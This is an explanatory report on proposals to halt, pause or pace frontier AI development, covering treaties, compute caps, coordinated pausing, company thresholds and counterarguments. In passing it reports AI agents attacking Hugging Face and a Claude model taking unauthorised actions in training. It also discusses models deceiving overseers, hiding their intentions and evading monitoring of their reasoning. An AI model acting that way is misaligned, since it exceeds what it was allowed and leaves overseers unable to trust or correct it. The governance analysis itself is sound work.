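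The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the count later passed 71,000. Signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited living scientists in AI, as well as Prince Harry and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon.

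Russell says the proposed prohibition is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (Hardin, 2026). He says it simply requires adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction. The organisers commissioned a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That claim goes beyond the poll, which found that only 5% supported the current lack of regulation.

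The 2025 demand is stricter than the 2023 one because it has no end date, but narrower because it allows new models that fall short of superintelligence. It does not specify where development towards superintelligence begins, who would judge the scientific consensus, or how to measure public support.

### Four possible responses to advanced AI

The MIRI team's *AI governance to avoid extinction* (May 2025) compares a halt with its main alternatives, rating four scenarios by how much risk each carries. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions or values become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

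| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

An "off switch" is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development whenever they chose. MIRI's *Summary* of the scenarios recommends building it even if a halt is not yet politically possible. People who disagree about whether to stop AI development might still agree that humanity should be able to stop it. Governments could use the switch after an AI disaster, or earlier, because a disaster small enough to serve as a warning may not come first. A short pause would then give them time to set up a long moratorium.

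In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide. Central control would make it easier to keep dangerous models from terrorists. But the project would have to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to steer it, and rivals might attack to prevent an American victory. MIRI adds that even if the United States won the race, power would pass to the AI systems.

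Under a light-touch approach, governments leave most decisions to companies, much as they did when the team wrote. Useful products arrive quickly, but companies race one another and powerful models spread. One proposed remedy is to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology. The team doubts that this would work against biological weapons, which seem much easier to make than to defend against.

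In the sabotage scenario, countries hold AI back by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. This requires little cooperation, but each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing and stop them in time. A mistake could start a war. Countries might also continue towards dangerous systems for economic reasons, even if none sought a military advantage.

The team judges only the halt acceptable, mainly because it is the only scenario with a low risk of losing control. That judgment depends heavily on the premise that alignment will not be solved during a race. Someone more hopeful about alignment would rate the national project and the light touch as less dangerous. The ratings are the team's own judgments, and those for the halt assume that it already works. The team lists the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback and acknowledges that a halt is not a complete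 strategy.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025 the team published a draft of the agreement that such a halt would need. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed that states ban training above one compute limit and regulate it above a lower one. The MIRI draft is much more detailed, although Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as guesses that need further study.

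The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries would join, and some might later gain seats. A technical body would run the system from day to day. Its director could change the main limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits on training are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

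| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

These limits are well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum for a new model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that maximum. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. The limit on further training includes reinforcement learning, so developers could not avoid the limits by shifting effort from pretraining to later stages. The technical body could permit larger runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

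To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so small undeclared clusters would be of little use for a banned training run. A centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Private owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them. Inspectors and sensors would check how operators used the chips, and the technical body would track new ones from the factory onward.

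Countries would have 120 days to find and consolidate all their covered clusters. That deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own estimates. Under the timeline in an appendix, the largest clusters would be monitored from the first day, those of about 1,000 chips by day 10 and those of about 100 by day 100. Countries would not register clusters close to the 16-chip limit until the second year.

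The draft restricts research as well as training, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model would need. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the training. A single discovery can also reduce the compute suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

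Governments would therefore ban or monitor research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general capabilities.

To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes such monitoring more practical than it might sound. It would still severely restrict scientific freedom. They also suggest that states consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

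### Non-members, cheating and withdrawal

The team estimates that Chinese companies would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore gives other countries reasons to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would normally be unable to buy the chips or the machines that make them.

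A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would first face diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage its computers, seize chips or attack data centres, even if the country had not signed the treaty. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions. The draft rules out using such attacks to take territory or change a government.

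A violation by the United States or China would be the hardest case. Short-notice inspections require consensus on the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also run its own intelligence effort, and any member with credible evidence could act without waiting for the council. The final safeguard between the two main parties would therefore be the threat of sabotage or force, which carries some of the dangers the team sees in the sabotage scenario.

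A member could leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice for a similar agreement. A non-member might build a frontier data centre in that time, and members would need to be able to respond. Shorter notice makes joining less risky for each country but gives the others less time to react when one withdraws.

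### Stages and the condition for ending the halt

Scher and colleagues do not expect countries to sign all this at once, and outline one possible path in six stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The world would work on the safety problems in the fifth and build superintelligence in the sixth.

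So the team does not intend the halt to be permanent, though it might last for decades. Its conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

- a record of several years in which alignment researchers had successfully solved problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

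World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft's articles include none of this. They give the agreement unlimited duration and leave changes to the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought researchers had shown safety.

That omission is normal for a treaty. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change and found none that set criteria for ending entirely. But AI restrictions might become very burdensome, so governments would want to know in advance how the restrictions could end.

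Leaving the decision to a council of experts has problems too. The experts might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments that appointed them, or accept more or less risk. Companies would try hard to meet any stated test, whether or not their systems were safe, while opponents of AI might try to keep the restrictions after the danger had passed. Governments could instead ask the experts to judge whether specific technical problems had been solved. That would be easier to check but might miss part of the danger. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, with a new organisation set up at the start to specify the conditions for safe development when the period ended.

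### How the treaty might fail

Scher and colleagues see two obvious threats, from a country that stays outside the agreement and from a member state that runs a secret project. They think strong monitoring and political will could contain both, but admit that it is hard to predict how well the measures would work. Because the draft agreement lets chips remain in use, a country that openly broke it could start a large training run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but would also give up the benefits of existing AI.

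The treaty could also fail if AI no longer needed so many chips. A few researchers using ordinary computers might find a much more efficient way to train models, or a different approach to AI, and inspectors would struggle to find them. If home computers became powerful enough for training, governments would have to either lose control of it or monitor private machines. The team considers such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

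Delay has already weakened one of the draft treaty's assumptions. The draft mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Since then, AI has taken over a substantial share of Anthropic's research and development. A treaty signed now would probably need much closer control over what existing models do, which they warn would be more invasive and might be impossible to verify.

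They also expect that governments could lose confidence in the agreement before anyone had solved alignment. If leaders suspected a secret project, they would have to decide whether to keep the halt and risk losing to that project, or end the halt and build superintelligence themselves.

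## The case for slowing down, or pausing on set conditions

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe would not stop frontier development today. They want developers to keep building but to slow down or stop at points defined in advance, and to create the means of stopping before anyone needs them. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies adopted versions of this middle position.

Supporters of a conditional pause accept much of the case for a halt, including that alignment is unsolved and that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them. They disagree with Scher and colleagues mainly about whether tests can warn that a dangerous capability is close. If tests can, a pause that begins with a failed test gives up much less than an immediate halt, because useful work continues until then.

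Some also see a danger in stopping. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. Pachocki calls this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but also describes racing forward at all costs as absurd.

A pause needs tests, inspectors and agreements, which can take years to set up, while a dangerous capability might appear within months. A government that started preparing only after a warning would probably be too late.

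### Pausing when a model fails a test

The scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software, manipulating people or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops building and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
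3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. They might hear of it from the developer, from a public announcement or from a shared auditor.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Unlike a general moratorium, this pause might never begin, or begin many times. It would cover post-training as well as large training runs. It would also restrict open models, because a developer can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. Participants would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers.

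Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing. The bar for failure should be very high, because a pause is so disruptive, but a test that misses a dangerous model defeats the purpose. They also leave "similar" undefined. Models can resemble one another in design, size, training data or compute, and frontier models are probably much alike in all of these. Depending on how broadly the term is defined, a pause could stop almost nobody or the whole industry.

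*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that they should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. This is strong support for the principle, but it leaves open the hardest question, which is how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

In the loosest version of the scheme, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure holds a developer to it. Developers could instead agree to pause together under certain conditions, or all use one auditor and agree to pause if any model fails its tests. In the strictest version, the law requires both the tests and the pause. In the two-developer game, public pressure and legal penalties make racing less attractive, while a shared auditor gives each developer better evidence that the other will stop.

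Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett regard this legal risk as one of the main obstacles, and suggest that passing warnings through a third party might reduce it. A law that ordered every company to pause should reduce it further, because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

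The obstacle remained three years later, in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the European Union cannot grant such a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

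### How company thresholds have changed

Leading developers have written their own thresholds into voluntary safety policies, such as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold in cybersecurity. The company cited this evidence and its agents' attack on Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. OpenAI also committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

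Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with plans to release the model.

So the Critical threshold determined which safeguards the company needed before it could continue, rather than setting a fixed stopping point. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes the policy similarly in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that the company will slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". The weakness is that OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are sufficient.

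Anthropic, by contrast, turned some of its unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry in February 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused some training environments after its model Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios quoted the company as saying it used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed computer environments in which models train.

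Thresholds have also moved to earlier points in development. *Coordinated Pausing* starts with tests of a model's capabilities, but a model can do damage during training or inside the company. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before wider internal use. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI.

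Pachocki wants governments to turn company policies into "widely mandated safety bars", with auditors, national agencies or international bodies to enforce them. That would make the companies' thresholds similar to the strictest version of the scheme proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*.

### Anthropic's June report

In late 2025, OpenAI asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. Anthropic was more definite in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026), writing that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that society and alignment research could keep up.

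That option did not yet exist. Anthropic argued that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Past arms control systems took decades to build, and Anthropic did not think the world had that long.

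If such a system existed, Anthropic expected to slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did so. It did not offer to pause alone. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

The Straits Times headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), went well beyond what Anthropic had requested, although the article quoted the request itself. A company can want the world to be able to stop AI development and still oppose stopping now. The Council on Foreign Relations published a response that welcomed the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling the technology.

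OpenAI took a similar position the following week. In a memo that Gizmodo quoted, its chief executive Sam Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

### The July statement

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that these companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for coordinating a slowdown.

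The statement's one request is for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately ...". It does not call for anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei and Pachocki signed the statement, as did the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

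Because the request was limited, people with different aims could support it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved. Another signatory, Dean W. Ball, wanted something milder. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as saying that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, pacing means that companies would still speed up, but by less than they otherwise would.

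### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further than the July statement and called for slower progress now, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that more capable agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage, and that such agents might exist within 6 to 12 months.

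The essay proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

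Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately. The other steps depend on other companies and governments, and he expected some to be much harder than others.

In the essay's version of pacing, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei also explained why a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show much more about what can go wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

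This argument is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for institutions. The 2023 letter also called for regulators, outside audits and tracking of computing power, and starting on those didn't require more capable models. Amodei's plan depends on institutions that a pause in 2023 might have helped to create.

Other companies responded quickly. Altman agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reproduces the post. Altman also expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right".

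OpenAI had already taken much of this position. Six days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. Lehane then called for mandatory national rules and international standards on when development should slow or stop.

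### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess a model whenever its training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block internal training as well as release |
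| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators employee-like access |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Stop training or deployment at capability thresholds unless safety and security have kept up |

US states could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

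Several of these rules could stop a particular model, but Amodei writes that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he rejects a general pause but accepts pausing models that fail to meet a standard.

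This differs in emphasis from Anthropic's June report. Both documents can treat a pause as infeasible while nobody can verify one, but "undesirable" is stronger than anything in the report, which said Anthropic would expect to join a temporary, verified pause.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show at each new threshold that they had adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should lie or how a developer would pass the check.

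### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the newest part of Amodei's proposal. He wants to use a waiting period to draw a line somewhere between the routine help AI already gives researchers and full recursive self-improvement.

Under the proposed law, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help improve future ones for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. If every new model had to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, there could be only about four generations a year, however fast AI research became. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26.

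Research would not stop during the wait, because developers could go on using older models. The rule only postpones the extra speed that a new model brings. Suppose that research goes *m* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of *w* days then delays progress by

*w* × (1 − 1/*m*) days.

The values of *m* below are only examples.

| Speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
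|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore, sensibly, has little effect when each model improves research only slightly, and a much larger one when progress could accelerate out of control. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater", because a developer might release many small improvements to its own researchers, each too minor to trigger the wait. The agency would need a way to measure their combined effect.

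Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, though it can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That figure seems to describe the combined effect of AI help, so the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller. If so, the wait would currently delay Anthropic by less than a week per model.

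Anthropic's other measures probably matter more. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

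Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

### The objection that 14 days is trivial

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's wait is almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop, the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The September essay seemed to him to propose slowing to 50 km/h, but he thought the driver should stop. After the November essay, he revised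 the 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

Häggström notes that the calculation is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Six waits would gain only 42 days if each new model made research twice as fast, and 14 days if each made it 1.2 times as fast.

Amodei presents the wait as a small first step. According to The Straits Times, he said that Anthropic might lengthen it, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Häggström's calculation also leaves out the six-week delay to pretraining. These points don't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself when Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

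Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. This is persuasive if one company's delay postpones the danger, but the delay achieves little if a rival would create the same danger just as soon. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a laboratory that held back alone achieved about 27% of the risk reduction that a common limit would bring. If that is roughly right, Anthropic could do a good deal more by itself, though much less than all the companies could together.

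### The objection that careful work is not enough

Amodei bases his position on the belief that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and societies, and that the right choices can make it very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He also supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, but complains that Amodei asserts the theory more than he argues for it.

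The dispute is about whether developers lack time and care, or the knowledge to make an AI safe. More time and care will help a developer that already knows how to do it properly. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a company can follow every known precaution and still fail.

Mowshowitz also criticises the strategy that Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic hopes that its safety practices will attract staff and customers, so that competitors copy them. Amodei says that new recruits are asked to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He concedes that leading the field also speeds it up, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less influence. Mowshowitz doesn't think that spreading Anthropic's practices justifies speeding up the field,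 because he considers even the best of them far from adequate.

Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* gives Mowshowitz some support from inside the industry. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, and seem unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to detect bad intentions, but its tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. Yet Pachocki also reports that Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so careful research does make progress. He warns, though, that this research may not stay far enough ahead of general capabilities.

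### The charge of commercial motive

Critics have questioned Anthropic's motives since its June report. Some competitors and White House officials said the company was exaggerating the dangers to slow its rivals. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before the report appeared. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Gizmodo argued that calls for a slowdown made the companies look like champions of safety without requiring much of them.

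A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026).

This answers the worry about small companies better than the worry about close rivals. A common speed limit helps whoever is ahead, because the others have less chance to catch up. The September essay presents this as a benefit, saying developers would get time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes an agreement easier for the leaders to accept but gives everyone else a reason to be suspicious of it.

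Publicity alone does not explain everything Anthropic has done. It delayed a major training run and held back new models while its shares were newly on the market, and it proposes a law that would let outsiders block its training. But the company calls its voluntary steps experiments, and until such a law exists it can end them at any time.

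## The case against pausing

People oppose a pause for reasons that partly conflict. Some think alignment is going well and that a pause would disrupt that progress. Some fear that a temporary ban would become permanent. Others accept that there is a real chance of extinction but think too many people would die during the wait. Still others believe AI's effects depend less on how fast it improves than on how well society adapts. Even a decisive objection to a worldwide halt may carry little weight against a 60-day waiting period.

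Several of these arguments took shape in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's overview of the debate, reports that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous but that they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Many participants had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but the organisers found nobody to defend that proposal. Some people wanted a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous, some a pause until regulators were ready, and some a total stop, while the AI researcher Nora Belrose wanted none of these.

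### A pause could backfire

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, distinguishes an ideal pause from the one governments would probably adopt. She expects the latter to bind only some Western countries and to leave out research on better chips. She argues that such a pause would make alignment research worse, make later progress more sudden, and push work towards secret laboratories and less careful countries.

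Belrose argues that alignment research, like other engineering, depends on trial and error. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch what it does, correct it and watch again. A pause in 2023 would have stopped this process at GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a test of alignment research without strong models to study. Researchers relied mostly on theory, and in her judgment they achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. Training on human feedback, which turned hard-to-control language models into useful assistants, came from work on the models themselves. It arguably made them more capable too, so she doubts that alignment research can flourish if capabilities don't advance.

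Belrose is also optimistic because a neural network is a "white box". Researchers can read and change every weight in it, which nobody can do with a brain. She argues that if a model were secretly planning murder, the planning would not help its score in training, and the training algorithm would almost surely make such planning less likely.

Sudden progress would leave less time for correction. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, people can use well-tested models to help align the new one. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps, and she thinks a pause would make a jump more likely. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers would put them all to use when the pause ended, a problem known as overhang.

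She also predicts that the least cautious researchers would take jobs, perhaps remotely, with laboratories in countries that had not paused. Safety researchers would need official approval for their experiments, and companies would design models that fell just outside the legal definition of "frontier". People would fight a culture war over when to lift the pause, and as other countries caught up, governments would come under pressure to lift it all at once.

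Part of this argument has held up well, though it now supports a different conclusion. Like Belrose, Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers needed stronger models to study. Researchers now have those models, and a pause at the level of late 2026 would leave them with agents like those that attacked Hugging Face to study. Some problems may appear only in stronger systems, but researchers would not have to go back to pure theory.

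Belrose's belief that progress will be gradual by default looks weaker. She based it partly on the diminishing returns from adding compute, but recursive self-improvement could still accelerate progress sharply. Anyone who shares her fear of sudden jumps therefore has a reason to want some way of slowing AI development.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and others also disputed the white-box argument, replying that a model might learn to please the people who have power over it while keeping different goals. The training algorithm can change every weight, but it responds only to how the model performs in training, so it would not necessarily remove a tendency that appears only outside training. The debate did not resolve this question, and Pachocki's 2026 essay treats it as still open.

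David Manheim, who favoured a pause until regulators were ready, answered the political argument by saying that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. Belrose had also argued that those who want a pause bear the burden of proof, because governments do not pause most new technologies. A reader of Belrose's essay on the forum LessWrong objected that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. The objection seems right, because the comparison can persuade only people who already think AI is about as safe as those technologies.

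Supporters of a pause in one country often defend it as a stopgap while governments work out international rules. Belrose replied that supporters can't assume such rules would follow, and asked whether the stopgap would be worse than nothing without them. The best answer is in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. This would limit the harm a failed stopgap could do, though the US would lose some of its lead.

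Belrose's argument about learning from new models, if anything, supports pacing, under which new models keep coming but in smaller steps. Her predictions about loopholes and departing researchers apply to any binding limit, though a mild limit would give companies less reason to evade it.

### A pause might never end

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, worried about a pause that lasted too long. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that society would place legal restrictions on advanced AI that

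- kept it from spreading for more than ten years longer than if governments had left it alone, and
- had no fixed, predictable end date, although they might not last forever.

Barnett calls this an indefinite pause. The range is a personal judgment about whether such restrictions will arise at all, so it is not an estimate of how often a short pause would become a long one.

He describes three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could impose one openly. They could extend a pause meant to be temporary, as Germany did after announcing a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011. Or regulators could keep tightening safety rules until hardly anyone could build anything, which he thinks has happened to American nuclear power since 1990.

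Barnett thinks a pause would naturally be extended. If companies have to prove that a system is safe, they may fail for decades, because a system could hide its intentions even from close inspection. The longer the pause lasted, the more nervous overhang would make governments about ending it. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change could also support the pause and prolong it after safety researchers were satisfied.

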